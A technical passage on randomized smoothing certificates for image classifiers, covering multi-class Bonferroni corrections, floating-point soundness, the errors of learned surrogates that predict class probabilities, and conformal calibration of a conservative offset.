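The discussion so far concerns the simple formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The two-probability formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), requires a lower bound on p_A and a single upper bound on the probabilities of all rival classes, and both must hold simultaneously. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for a class with k hits is defined symmetrically to the lower bound, as the largest p for which P(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) is at least the failure level.

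The Bonferroni correction is the usual way to make several bounds hold together. The probability that at least one of c bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are related, so giving each bound a failure level of α/c keeps the total at or below α. Delattre and colleagues apply it with c equal to the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each bound has a failure level of one in a million. If all 10,000 evaluations agree, the correction lowers the largest radius from 3.20σ to 2.99σ.

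Voráček proposes dividing α between only two bounds, one for the top class and one for the rival class predicted most often in the sample. For a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1, he reports that this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 with the simple formula to 0.61.

Delattre and colleagues argue that this allocation breaks the Bonferroni correction because it relies on a false assumption about how the bounds depend on each other. They give a counterexample involving simultaneous inferences for a multinomial distribution, the several-class version of the binomial.

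However, a certificate does not need simultaneous bounds for all classes, and Voráček's defence is sound if separate evaluations have already chosen the top class, as in CERTIFY. Let B be the true runner-up. The rival with the most hits has at least as many hits as B, so its upper bound is at least as high as B's. The reported upper bound can therefore fall below p_B only if B's own bound does too. Because B is a fixed class, this happens with probability at most α/2. With the α/2 for the top class, the total failure probability is at most α. If the same evaluations also choose the top class, this argument no longer applies, and correcting for all classes is the safe choice.

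The class partitioning method of Delattre and colleagues reduces the number of bounds by merging unlikely classes. The algorithm uses the first n₀ evaluations to identify the two most frequent classes and puts all the others in a group. While the group has more total hits than the second most frequent class, the algorithm removes the group's most frequent class and treats it separately. It then runs f on n new noisy copies and computes a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for each rival and for the group. Each bound has failure level α/c*, where c* is the number of classes and groups that remain.

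The largest of the upper bounds replaces p_B, which is valid because a group's probability is at least that of any class in it. On ImageNet, c* was typically between 3 and 5. With c* = 3 and 10,000 agreeing evaluations, the ceiling is 3.16σ, so most of the loss from the full correction disappears.

Delattre and colleagues compared the three approaches on 500 ImageNet and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10,000 evaluations per image. At high noise levels, where the probability spreads over several classes, the full correction with the two-probability formula certified more than Clopper-Pearson with the simple formula, and class partitioning did about as well as the full correction. At low noise levels, the simple formula was better, and class partitioning came close to it. Class partitioning did best at intermediate noise levels, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet, and needed no extra network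 evaluations. The results are shown only as curves, so the gains are hard to quantify. Class partitioning looks most useful when nobody knows beforehand how concentrated the class probabilities will be.

### What the guarantee assumes

The number of hits follows a binomial distribution only if the evaluations are independent and have the same hit probability. Each evaluation at an input therefore needs its own noise, and f must behave the same way on every call. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards, which would make a certificate from the first million calls worthless. The hits must also come from actual runs of f, so the bound gives no guarantee for counts that a network has predicted.

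The number of evaluations must be fixed before anyone looks at the results. Sampling until the radius is large enough creates many chances for a misleading count. Running CERTIFY ten times on an input and keeping the largest radius has the same problem, and can raise the failure probability to almost 1% at α = 0.001. Sampling until a result is clear requires a different kind of bound, one that allows for repeated looks at the data.

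The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round pixel values when they store them as floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, and round again when they add noise. Voráček and Hein showed that these small errors can have a large effect on a certificate. The theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs, and rounding can destroy much of that overlap. In one of their examples, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26, although a point only about 0.8 away received a different answer. Taking more samples does not help, because the false certificate results from rounding rather than sampling error.

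They designed the classifiers in these examples to expose the problem, and they found no substantial difference for the ordinary networks they tested. They are concerned about a supplier who would gain from a false certificate, for instance when a regulator requires evidence of robustness. They also point out that failing to find a counterexample for ordinary networks does not prove that the certificates are correct.

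Their remedy works for inputs with a fixed set of possible values, such as the 256 brightness levels of an image. It rounds each noisy copy to a fixed grid before f receives it, and draws the rounded values directly from random integers, with probabilities computed to high precision. The procedure then assumes only a source of fair coin tosses. In the example above, it correctly certified a radius of 0.6. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with an ordinary network, its certified accuracy differed from the standard procedure's by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius.

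Certification time depends on how the noise is produced. Drawing new noise for every CIFAR-10 image took 31.7 seconds per image, while the standard procedure took 9.82 seconds. Drawing 100,000 noise samples once and using them for all images reduced the time to 9.87 seconds. Each certificate remains valid when images share noise, because the evaluations at any one image are still independent.

### Many certificates together

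The failure level α applies to each input separately. With α = 0.001, a test set of 500 images can have up to 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 false certificates on average. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one false certificate can be as high as 39%. For the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, the average can be as high as 10.

Sharing noise between images leaves these averages unchanged but can make failures occur together, because one unlucky set of noise samples may affect many images. Cohen and colleagues' correction to certified accuracy uses Bernstein's inequality, which assumes independent failures, so it does not apply directly when all images share the same noise.

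If all 500 certificates must hold simultaneously with probability 99.9%, the Bonferroni correction sets the failure level for each image to 0.001/500, or two in a million. With 100,000 evaluations per image, this lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

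## What a learned surrogate gets wrong

A surrogate uses patterns in other images to predict the class probabilities at the input we want to certify, without drawing any noise samples at that input. Its errors therefore have several causes, and more noisy evaluations reduce only one of them.

### Building a surrogate

The procedure starts with a trained base classifier f, a noise level σ and a set of training images. For each training image, we run f on n copies with noise of level σ, count how often it returns each class and divide the counts by n. If f returns "dog" on 9,000 of 10,000 copies, "wolf" on 600 and "fox" on 400, the training targets for that image are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. We then adjust the surrogate's parameters to reduce a loss that measures how far its outputs for the clean images are from these targets.

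The same targets can serve for many training runs, but they describe one base classifier f at one noise level σ, so changing either requires new targets and a new surrogate.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained separate residual networks with 20, 56 or 110 layers. Park and colleagues started from a copy of f and, in their main experiments, retrained only its head, the final part that turns internal features into class probabilities. They reasoned that f's features should vary little under noise because f had already been trained on noisy images.

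### Where the errors come from

The targets contain finite-sample error. If f returns a class with probability p, its observed frequency over n evaluations has variance p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.018 with 500 evaluations, 0.004 with 10,000 and 0.0013 with 100,000. Some of this noise averages out in training, because each parameter of the surrogate depends on thousands of images.

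To check whether one round of sampling is enough, Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the sampling 50 times for each of 50 images, with 100,000 evaluations per round. They report an average variance of up to 4.4% of the number of samples and conclude that one round suffices. The conclusion is right, but the percentage is a poor measure of the noise. The variance of a count is np(1 − p), so dividing it by n gives p(1 − p), which doesn't depend on the number of samples. The standard deviation is more informative. At the highest noise level, it was about 66 counts in 100,000, or less than 0.1 percentage points.

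Approximation error can remain even with perfect targets, because the surrogate may be unable to represent the true probabilities, and more sampling does not fix this. Suppose we retrain only the head, and two clean images have the same internal features. The head must give both images the same output, even if f returns the top class with probability 0.95 for one and 0.75 for the other. Predicting 0.85 for both minimizes the usual loss, but it is 0.10 too high for the second image.

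Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the network's best parameters. Park and colleagues showed how much the starting point can matter by training all parameters of the same network on the same CIFAR-100 targets, once from the weights of f and once from random weights. For each held-out image, they subtracted a sampled lower bound on the probability of the predicted class from the surrogate top probability q_A. When training started from f, this excess was zero or less, after rounding, for about three quarters of the images. When training started from random weights, an allowance of 0.73 was needed to cover the same share.

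Both runs could in principle reach the same parameters, so approximation error and noisy targets cannot explain the difference. The random start may have led to a worse fit on the training images, or to an equally good fit that did not generalize to new ones. The published figures do not show which of these happened.

Generalisation error is the surrogate's failure to carry over to new images. The surrogate is trained on targets only for its training images, so it can match those closely and still predict poorly for other images. When Park and colleagues retrained every parameter on CIFAR-100, starting from f, the error on held-out targets was lowest after about two of 500 epochs (passes through the training data).

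The surrogates may also err in the unsafe direction, because both learn from images on which f was trained, and f probably recognises noisy copies of those images more reliably than noisy copies of new ones. The targets would then be higher than the probabilities typical of new images. Zargarbashi and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own method, the data for calibrating a certificate that needs less computation must not include f's training images, because f behaves differently on them than on new inputs.

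| Source of error | Effect of more evaluations per target | What else can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy targets | Standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n | More training images |
| Approximation | None | A more flexible network, or retraining more of it |
| Optimisation | Little or none | Better starting weights, longer or better training |
| Generalisation | Little or none | More training images, stopping earlier |

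Park and colleagues varied the number of evaluations, n, from 500 to 10,000, and certified accuracy at radius zero changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on each of four datasets. The probabilities near the threshold changed more. On CIFAR-100, the share of test images with a corrected top probability between 0.5 and 0.75 fell from 28% to 24%.

### Accelerated Smoothing

For their method, Accelerated Smoothing, Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled class counts from CIFAR-10 base classifiers trained on noisy images, at σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Sampling the dataset with 100,000 evaluations per image took 180 to 190 hours. Training a surrogate on the counts then took 15 to 70 minutes, depending on its depth.

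The certification algorithm for a new input x has four steps:

1. Run PREDICT on 100 noisy copies of x to find the smoothed classifier's class ĉ.
2. Run the surrogate once on the clean x and multiply its output probabilities by N, normally 100,000. Call the results counts.
3. Abstain if the class with the highest count is not ĉ.
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for that count out of N, and report a radius or abstain as in CERTIFY.

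The surrogate's certified accuracies are close to those of ordinary sampling. At σ = 0.25, ordinary smoothing with 100,000 evaluations certified 43.1% of test images at radius 0.5, and the 20-layer surrogate certified 42.3%. Ordinary smoothing with only 100 evaluations certified none, because that few evaluations cannot certify a radius as large as 0.5. The average certified radius was 0.435 with full sampling, 0.390 with the surrogate and 0.206 with 100 evaluations.

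At σ = 0.5, the 20-layer surrogate certified slightly more images than full sampling at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. This is suspicious because with 100,000 evaluations, the sampled radius is usually only a little below the largest radius that the theorem can justify, so a valid method has little room to do better.

### Why the correction is not a confidence bound

If an input has p_A = 0.80 but the surrogate predicts 0.90, then with N = 100,000 the algorithm computes a count of 90,000. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound for that count at α = 0.001 is about 0.897, which removes 0.003 of the 0.10 error. The reported radius is about 1.26σ, while the true radius is 0.84σ.

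If f is the half-space classifier from the worst-case argument, a perturbation as large as the reported radius lowers the top class's probability from 0.80 to 0.34. The smoothed classifier g already returns another class at a much smaller perturbation.

The bound is valid only for hits from actual runs of f. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that the count must follow a binomial distribution, but the 90,000 is the surrogate's prediction multiplied by a constant, not a count from noisy evaluations at this input. It is the same every time we run the surrogate. Real sampling would give about 80,000 hits with a standard deviation of 126, so a count of 90,000 would be 79 standard deviations too high.

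In ordinary certification, a larger N means more evidence about the input. With the surrogate, N is a number the user enters, and the surrogate's output does not depend on it. For the same prediction of 0.90, entering N = 100 gives a radius of 0.76σ, which happens to be safe for this input. Entering 1,000 gives 1.11σ, and ten million gives 1.28σ. The user can make the correction as small as they like without learning anything about f.

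The 100 real evaluations in the first step don't prevent the error either. They correctly identify "dog" as the top class, but the algorithm then discards the count. A count of 80 would be strong evidence against a probability of 0.90, since a class with that probability gets 80 or fewer hits in only 0.2% of samples of this size.

The Laplace-bridged method of Lin and colleagues raises a related issue, although it uses no trained surrogate and draws random samples. It approximates the network's features around x by a linear function and uses that function to compute how noise would spread the network's class scores. It converts the result into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It then samples from this distribution many times, counts how often the top class has the largest entry, and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the count.

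This count is binomial, but its hit probability is that of the Dirichlet approximation, not of f. If the approximation gives 0.90 where f has 0.80, more draws only bring the lower bound closer to 0.90. A guarantee for f therefore needs a separate argument that the approximation does not exceed p_A. This cannot be assumed, because the linear step is meant for small noise, and noise with σ = 0.25 has a norm of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image.

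### How large the errors were

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the surrogate's radius with the sampled radius for each CIFAR-10 test image. They counted an image only if both radii were above 0.25, and gave the shares as percentages of the whole test set:

| σ | Layers | Radius above the sampled one | Average excess | Radius below the sampled one | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 20.8% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 16.8% |
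| 0.25 | 56 | 19.2% | 29.3% | 35.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 110 | 18.7% | 27.0% | 35.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 22.9% | 36.9% | 26.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.5 | 56 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.5 | 110 | 20.0% | 27.1% | 30.1% | 18.0% |

For about a fifth of test images, the surrogate radius was above the sampled one, by an average of 27% to 37%. Among the images whose radius was classed as too high or too low, 34% to 46% were too high. This explains how the certified accuracies could look so similar, since an image that wrongly passes a radius threshold can offset one that wrongly falls short, although this doesn't help someone relying on the first image's certificate.

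The table includes only images for which both radii exceed 0.25, which leaves out some of the cases that matter most. If sampling gives a radius of 0.2 or abstains, and the surrogate gives 0.3, the image is excluded. With σ = 0.25, the example with p_A = 0.80 would be missing for this reason.

A deeper surrogate helped somewhat. Going from 20 to 110 layers reduced the average excess from 32.7% to 27.0% at σ = 0.25, and from 36.9% to 27.1% at σ = 0.5. The share of images with too high a radius fell by only two or three percentage points.

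### Could the sampled radii be too low instead?

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out a weakness in the comparison. A surrogate's radius can exceed the sampled radius and still be valid, because the sampled radius is itself a lower bound.

We can estimate how much the Clopper-Pearson correction lowers the sampled radius. At σ = 0.25 with the 20-layer surrogate, the images whose surrogate radius was too high had an average sampled radius of 0.533, or 2.13σ, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.983. At that probability, with 100,000 evaluations and α = 0.001, the correction typically lowers the radius by about 0.008. The surrogate exceeded the sampled radius by 0.139 on average, about 18 times as much. At σ = 0.5, the correction is about 0.01 and the average excess was 0.205.

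The correction can be much larger when all 100,000 evaluations agree, because the sampled radius is then at its maximum of 3.81σ. But such an image cannot be among the overestimates, because the surrogate's count cannot exceed 100,000 either and its radius therefore has the same maximum.

Sampling slack could therefore explain only the smallest overestimates. Their number is not published, but we can estimate it roughly from the spread of the errors. The standard deviation of the excess was slightly below its mean, which suggests a roughly exponential distribution. If the distribution is exponential, about 6% of the overestimates at σ = 0.25 would be smaller than 0.008. Most of the others must be false certificates, and they would make up well over a tenth of the test set, whereas the usual failure level allows one image in a thousand.

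The probability errors behind these radii were modest. At σ = 0.25, an increase in radius from 0.533 to 0.672 corresponds to a probability of 0.996 instead of 0.983. At σ = 0.5, the average overestimate corresponds to about 0.97 instead of 0.94. An error of one to four percentage points would be acceptable for most purposes, but the slope of Φ⁻¹ is so steep here that it makes the radius a quarter or a third too large. Noise in the targets is far too small to explain the error, because its standard deviation at these probabilities is below 0.1 percentage points. The error must come mainly from approximation, optimisation and generalisation.

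Bhardwaj and colleagues say the main issue with their method is the lack of mathematical understanding, and they call for a stronger framework to support the surrogate's estimates. They also note that the surrogate does not estimate the uncertainty of its output, and suggest using Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty in their parameters. Lin and colleagues likewise describe the speedups as empirical and say that the method lacks formal guarantees.

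### Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The loss function is one possible source of error that we can examine exactly. Park and colleagues use cross-entropy. For a target p̂ and a surrogate output q, it is

CE(p̂, q) = −Σ p̂ₖ ln qₖ,

where the sum runs over the classes k. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p̂ + q)/2:

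JS(p̂, q) = ½ Σ p̂ₖ ln(p̂ₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/mₖ).

With exact targets, both losses are smallest when q equals the true probabilities p, but they respond differently to noise in the targets. Cross-entropy is linear in the target p̂, so its average over noisy targets equals its value at the average target, which is p. Its gradient, which training uses to update the parameters, is also linear in p̂. At any fixed parameters, the gradient from a noisy target is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient from the true probabilities.

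The Jensen-Shannon divergence is not linear in p̂, because p̂ appears inside the logarithms. Take two classes, a true top probability of 0.8 and a current surrogate output of 0.9. Suppose the sampled target is either 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability. The slopes of the two losses with respect to the surrogate's output are:

| Target | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
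| 0.7 | 2.22 | 0.405 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1.11 | 0.203 |
| True probability, 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.231 |

For cross-entropy, the average slope equals the slope at 0.8. For Jensen-Shannon, it is 12% too small, so training pulls the output down too weakly. Park and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that this bias is proportional to the variance of the target and so shrinks as 1/n.

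With the next term of the expansion included, the output that minimises the average Jensen-Shannon loss for two classes is higher than p_A by about (2p_A − 1)/(4n). This bias is in the unsafe direction, but it is tiny. With K classes that all have appreciable probability, the numerator becomes Kp_A − 1. For ten classes, p_A = 0.8 and n = 100,000 evaluations, the output would be too high by about 0.00002, while the errors behind the false radii were hundreds of times larger.

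Cross-entropy is still the cleaner choice, especially with few evaluations per target. But the bias of the Jensen-Shannon gradient cannot explain the overestimates in Accelerated Smoothing. Park and colleagues suggest this bias as a reason the Accelerated Smoothing surrogate did badly in their comparison, where n was 10,000. The starting weights look like a better explanation, because Park and colleagues' cross-entropy surrogate also needed a very large correction on CIFAR-100 when it started from random weights.

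### Why an unbiased gradient does not make a safe surrogate

The cross-entropy gradient is unbiased only at parameters that do not depend on the noise in the targets. Training fits the parameters to those same targets, so the trained surrogate can reflect their noise. Park and colleagues make this point and add that approximation and optimisation error may also remain.

A surrogate trained with an unbiased gradient can still overestimate the true probability. Suppose it fits every training target exactly. Its output on each training image is then the sampled frequency p̂, which is the plug-in estimate and is too high about half of the time. On new images, the surrogate also has generalisation error.

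Errors that cancel out across images can still make individual radii too large. In the earlier example of two images with the same features, the output of 0.85 is right on average, since the true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.75. But the second image gets a radius of 1.04σ, while its true radius is 0.67σ. Training with cross-entropy doesn't push outputs below the true probability, because the loss is lowest at the true probability, even though it penalises an overestimate more than an equal underestimate. At a true probability of 0.8, for example, an output of 0.9 raises the loss by 0.044 and an output of 0.7 raises it by 0.026.

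Choosing the top class also adds an upward bias. Suppose two classes each have a true probability of 0.5, and the surrogate outputs 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other, with either order equally likely. Each output is unbiased, but q_A is the larger of the two, so it is always 0.6, and the formula gives a radius of 0.25σ when the true radius is zero.

A lower bound therefore has to come from a separate step after training. Park and colleagues treat the surrogate's output as a fast estimate and subtract an offset, which they set by measuring the surrogate's overestimates on a calibration set.

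## Setting a conservative offset by conformal calibration

The offset comes from split conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to bound the error on a new input. The method splits the data into one part that trains the model and another, the calibration set, that measures its errors. Researchers mostly use it to produce prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It suits a surrogate because it does not require knowing where the errors come from or what distribution they follow.

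### Bounding a new error by its rank

Suppose we draw 19 people at random and line them up from shortest to tallest. A twentieth person drawn the same way is equally likely to belong in any of the 20 places, so with probability 18/20 she is no taller than the 18th person in the original line. This holds whatever the distribution of heights.

The argument requires exchangeability. Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects which cards can follow. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains the condition to mean that the new point has no special status among the calibration data.

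Now take M calibration errors and one new error, all exchangeable. If no two are equal, the new error's rank among all M + 1 is equally likely to be any number from 1 to M + 1. The new error is at most the j-th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is at most j, which has probability j/(M + 1). To make this at least 1 − γ, where γ is the permitted failure probability, we choose

j = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − γ)⌉,

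where the brackets mean rounding up. Equal errors can only raise the probability.

The formula has M + 1 rather than M because the new error is ranked together with the M calibration errors. With ten calibration errors, 90% of them are at or below the ninth smallest, but a new error is at or below it with probability only 9/11, or about 82%, so for γ = 0.1 we need the tenth smallest.

Rounding up raises the probability of success only slightly above the target. If there are no ties, this probability is less than 1 − γ + 1/(M + 1), so with a thousand calibration errors it exceeds the target by less than 0.1 percentage points. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) gives lower and upper bounds of this kind and credits the theorem to a 2018 paper by Lei and colleagues.

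### From residuals to an offset

Park and colleagues apply this to the surrogate's overestimates. They cannot observe an overestimate exactly, because the true probability is unknown even on the calibration set, so they replace it with a Clopper-Pearson lower bound. From here on, δ stands for the offset and not for a perturbation. The calibration has four steps:

1. Run the surrogate on each clean calibration input xᵢ. Note its top class ĉ and the probability q_A(xᵢ) that it gives to this class.
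2. Run f on n noisy copies of xᵢ, count how many return ĉ, and compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound Lᵢ for that count at failure level β.
3. Compute the residual rᵢ = q_A(xᵢ) − Lᵢ.
4. Sort the M residuals and take the j-th smallest, with j as above. This is δ, unless it is negative, in which case δ is zero.

The surrogate runs once on each new input x. If q_A(x) − δ is above 1/2, the method reports the class ĉ and the radius σΦ⁻¹(q_A(x) − δ). Otherwise it abstains.

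Unlike CERTIFY, this procedure does not need a separate first sample to choose the class, because the surrogate's top class depends only on the clean input. The class is therefore fixed before any noise is sampled, so the count in step 2 follows a binomial distribution.

The calibration inputs do not need correct labels, because the residuals compare the surrogate with f, not with the true labels. The inputs must come from the same distribution as those the system will receive in deployment, and they must not have been used to train the surrogate.

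Setting a negative offset to zero is a precaution that the guarantee does not require. A negative offset means that the surrogate's outputs are below even the sampled lower bounds for nearly all calibration inputs. Subtracting it would raise q_A, and setting it to zero prevents this.

### A worked example

This example uses M = 19 calibration images, γ = 0.1, β = 0.001 and n = 10,000. For one image, the surrogate predicts "dog" with probability 0.91, and f returns "dog" on 8,510 of the 10,000 noisy copies. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.84, so the residual is about 0.91 − 0.84 = 0.07.

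Suppose there are 19 residuals which, sorted in ascending order, start at −0.06 and end with 0.05, 0.07 and 0.21. For 90% coverage, the offset is the 18th residual, 0.07, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18.

If the surrogate assigns a new image a top-class probability q_A of 0.83 and σ = 0.25, the uncorrected radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.83), or about 0.24. Subtracting the offset of 0.07 lowers the probability to 0.76 and the radius to about 0.18. An image with q_A = 0.55 would get no certificate, because its corrected probability of 0.48 is below one half.

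The failure level can matter a great deal when the calibration set is this small. With γ = 0.05, j becomes 19 and the offset is the largest residual, 0.21. The corrected probability for the new image is then 0.62, and the radius falls to 0.08.

### Why the offset gives a lower bound

Park and colleagues prove that, for a new input x,

P(q_A(x) − δ ≤ p_A(x)) ≥ 1 − β − γ.

The proof assumes that f, the surrogate, σ, n, β and γ are fixed before the calibration inputs and x are drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose we ran f on n noisy copies of x, which we don't do in practice, and computed the Clopper-Pearson lower bound L(x) for the surrogate's top class ĉ. The residual at x would then be r(x) = q_A(x) − L(x).

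1. The M calibration residuals and r(x) are exchangeable. Each input comes with its own noise draws, these pairs of input and noise are independent and follow the same distribution, and every residual is the same function of its pair.
2. By the rank argument, r(x) is at most the j-th smallest calibration residual with probability at least 1 − γ. Since δ is at least as large as that residual, q_A(x) − δ ≤ L(x).
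3. By the Clopper-Pearson guarantee, L(x) is at most the true probability of ĉ at x, with probability at least 1 − β.
4. The true probability of ĉ is at most p_A(x), because p_A(x) is the largest class probability. This always holds, even if the surrogate has picked the wrong class.

Together these steps give

q_A(x) − δ ≤ L(x) ≤ P(f(x + ε) = ĉ) ≤ p_A(x).

The chain of inequalities can fail only if the inequality in step 2 or step 3 fails, which happens with probability at most γ + β by the same argument as in the Bonferroni correction. The final statement does not contain L(x), so it does not require taking the sample at x.

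The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, the new input, and the noise, so the guarantee is marginal rather than per-input.

The theorem behind the radius applies to the smoothed classifier g, but a system that uses a surrogate returns the surrogate's class ĉ, which may differ from g's. A corollary addresses this mismatch. Checking directly that ĉ is g's class would require the noisy evaluations that the surrogate is meant to avoid, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used 100 per input for this check.

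Park and colleagues show that if the radius is positive, meaning q_A(x) − δ is above 1/2, and the chain of inequalities holds, then the true probability of ĉ is also above 1/2. As with CERTIFY, it follows that g returns ĉ at x and everywhere within the reported radius. The probability that a new input gets a positive radius and either conclusion is false is at most β + γ.

### Why β counts only once

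Calibration computes M Clopper-Pearson bounds, and some may be false. With β = 0.001 and 2,000 calibration inputs, the expected number of false bounds is at most two. A false bound is too high, which makes the residual too small and could lower δ.

The proof allows for this. The imagined bound L(x) is as likely to be too high as a calibration bound at a randomly drawn input, so the residuals remain exchangeable. Only step 3 converts a sampled quantity into a true probability, and only at the new input.

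The conversion to lower bounds is necessary. If we computed the residuals from the observed frequencies instead, Step 2 would show only that q_A(x) − δ is probably at most the frequency we would observe at x, and an observed frequency is above the true probability about half of the time.

### An earlier guarantee that left out sampling error

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) combined conformal prediction with smoothing earlier, but its method had a gap at this point. It aimed to build prediction sets that contain the correct label even after an attacker has perturbed the input. Ordinary conformal sets lose coverage under attack because a perturbed input is no longer exchangeable with the clean calibration inputs. On CIFAR-10, an attack reduced their coverage from 90% to about 30%.

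Their method scores how badly each label fits an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averages the score over Gaussian noise and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. As in the radius formula, a perturbation of norm t can change the result by at most t/σ. They compute the usual conformal threshold on clean calibration inputs and raise it by t/σ, so any label the original threshold would include for the clean input stays in the set after the perturbation.

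Gendler and colleagues proved coverage for the exact average over the noise, but their algorithm estimates that average from a finite number of noisy copies. They pointed this out and suggested bounding the approximation error as future work.

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) argued in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the guarantee is invalid in practice without such a bound. The limit of t/σ applies to exact averages, but two sampled averages can differ by more because of the noise draws.

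Yan and colleagues repair this by using the sampled average as the conformal score. Sampled scores are exchangeable if every input gets its own noise draws, so the conformal threshold is valid for the clean test input. They then apply Hoeffding's inequality twice, first to bound the exact average at the clean input using the sampled one, and then to bound the sampled average at the perturbed input using the exact one. Each bound fails with probability at most β, so they compute the threshold for a coverage of 1 − α + 2β to obtain a final coverage of 1 − α.

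The proof for the surrogate uses the same device. Under attack, the defender never sees the clean test input, so the sampled average at that input is also hypothetical. Both proofs compare sampled quantities with each other in the conformal step and convert them to exact ones only at the test point.

With the repaired guarantee alone, the sets often contained every label, which is valid but useless. Yan and colleagues had to transform the scores and change the training of the classifier to get informative sets, which were up to 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet.

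Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduced the number of noisy evaluations needed by recording only whether each noisy score reaches a threshold. The number of scores that reach it is binomial, so the Clopper-Pearson bound can replace looser inequalities. They report small prediction sets with about 150 evaluations per CIFAR-10 image, where earlier methods typically used around 10,000.

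They also note that sampled scores stay exchangeable with any number of noisy evaluations, so prediction sets for clean inputs need no correction. The correction is needed when the argument uses a robustness theorem about exact probabilities, as it does for the surrogate's radius.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski require the bounds for all calibration inputs and all classes of the test input to hold simultaneously, so they divide the allowed failure probability among these bounds. With 200 calibration inputs, ten classes and a total of 0.01 for sampling error, each bound may fail with a probability of about 0.00005.

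The same approach would work for the surrogate but would make the offset larger. With 1,999 calibration inputs and a total error probability of 0.0005, each Clopper-Pearson margin would be about one and a half times as wide as in Park and colleagues' version.

### One number for every source of error

Each residual is a sum of two parts:

r = (q_A − true probability of ĉ) + (true probability of ĉ − L).

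The first part of the residual is the surrogate's overestimate at that input, which may come from noisy targets, approximation, optimisation, poor generalisation or the upward bias of choosing the largest output. The residual contains their combined effect, so there is no need to estimate them separately. The second part is the margin of the Clopper-Pearson bound. With β = 0.001, this margin is typically no more than about 0.016 for 10,000 noisy evaluations and can reach about 0.07 for 500.

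Residuals also reflect errors in the surrogate's predicted class. If the surrogate predicts "wolf" with probability 0.90 but f returns "wolf" on only 20% of the noisy copies, the residual is about 0.71.

The guarantee therefore holds for a surrogate of any quality, but a bad surrogate gets a large offset, which leads to small radii and many abstentions. Park and colleagues could apply the same calibration to a surrogate trained with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, even though its training loss has a biased gradient.

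Overestimates on some images no longer cancel against underestimates on others, as they can in an average. For the earlier pair of images with identical features, the surrogate outputs 0.85 while the true probabilities are 0.95 and 0.75, so the residuals are −0.10 and 0.10, ignoring sampling error. If images like the second are common, δ has to be large enough for most of them, because it comes from the upper end of the sorted list. Images like the first get the same deduction, although the surrogate already underestimates them. With δ = 0.10, their corrected probability is 0.75 instead of the true 0.95, and their radius is 0.67σ instead of 1.64σ.

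A single number also does not show how to improve the surrogate. It takes separate experiments to find out whether an offset of 0.10 is due to too few training images or to an inflexible network.

### The minimum size of the calibration set

The j-th smallest of M residuals exists only if j is at most M. This requires (M + 1)(1 − γ) ≤ M, which rearranges to

M ≥ 1/γ − 1.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) states the same condition as γ ≥ 1/(M + 1). If M is too small to meet this condition, no finite offset has the guarantee, because even the largest residual does not rank high enough. A γ of 0.1 needs at least nine calibration inputs, and a γ of 0.01 needs at least 99.

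To match the usual failure level of 0.001, we could set β and γ to 0.0005 each, which requires at least 1,999 calibration inputs. At 100,000 noisy evaluations per input and the speeds Cohen and colleagues measured on their graphics card, evaluating these inputs would take about 8 hours for CIFAR-10 and 61 hours for ImageNet. This is needed only once for each combination of f, surrogate and σ. Park and colleagues calibrated on a tenth of each test set (1,000 images for CIFAR-10), so they could not have chosen a γ below 1/1,001.

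At the minimum size, δ is the largest residual, so if the surrogate is confidently wrong about just one of the 1,999 images, with a residual of 0.71, no later input can be certified. A larger set makes δ less dependent on any one image. With 19,999 inputs and the same γ, δ is the tenth-largest residual.

But more calibration inputs do not help if confident mistakes are common. For γ = 0.0005, the offset has to cover all but about one input in 2,000, so a surrogate that makes such mistakes on one input in 500 will get a very large offset.

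### The cap on the radius

A constant offset limits every radius. Since q_A cannot exceed 1, the corrected probability cannot exceed 1 − δ, and no certificate can have a radius above

σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ).

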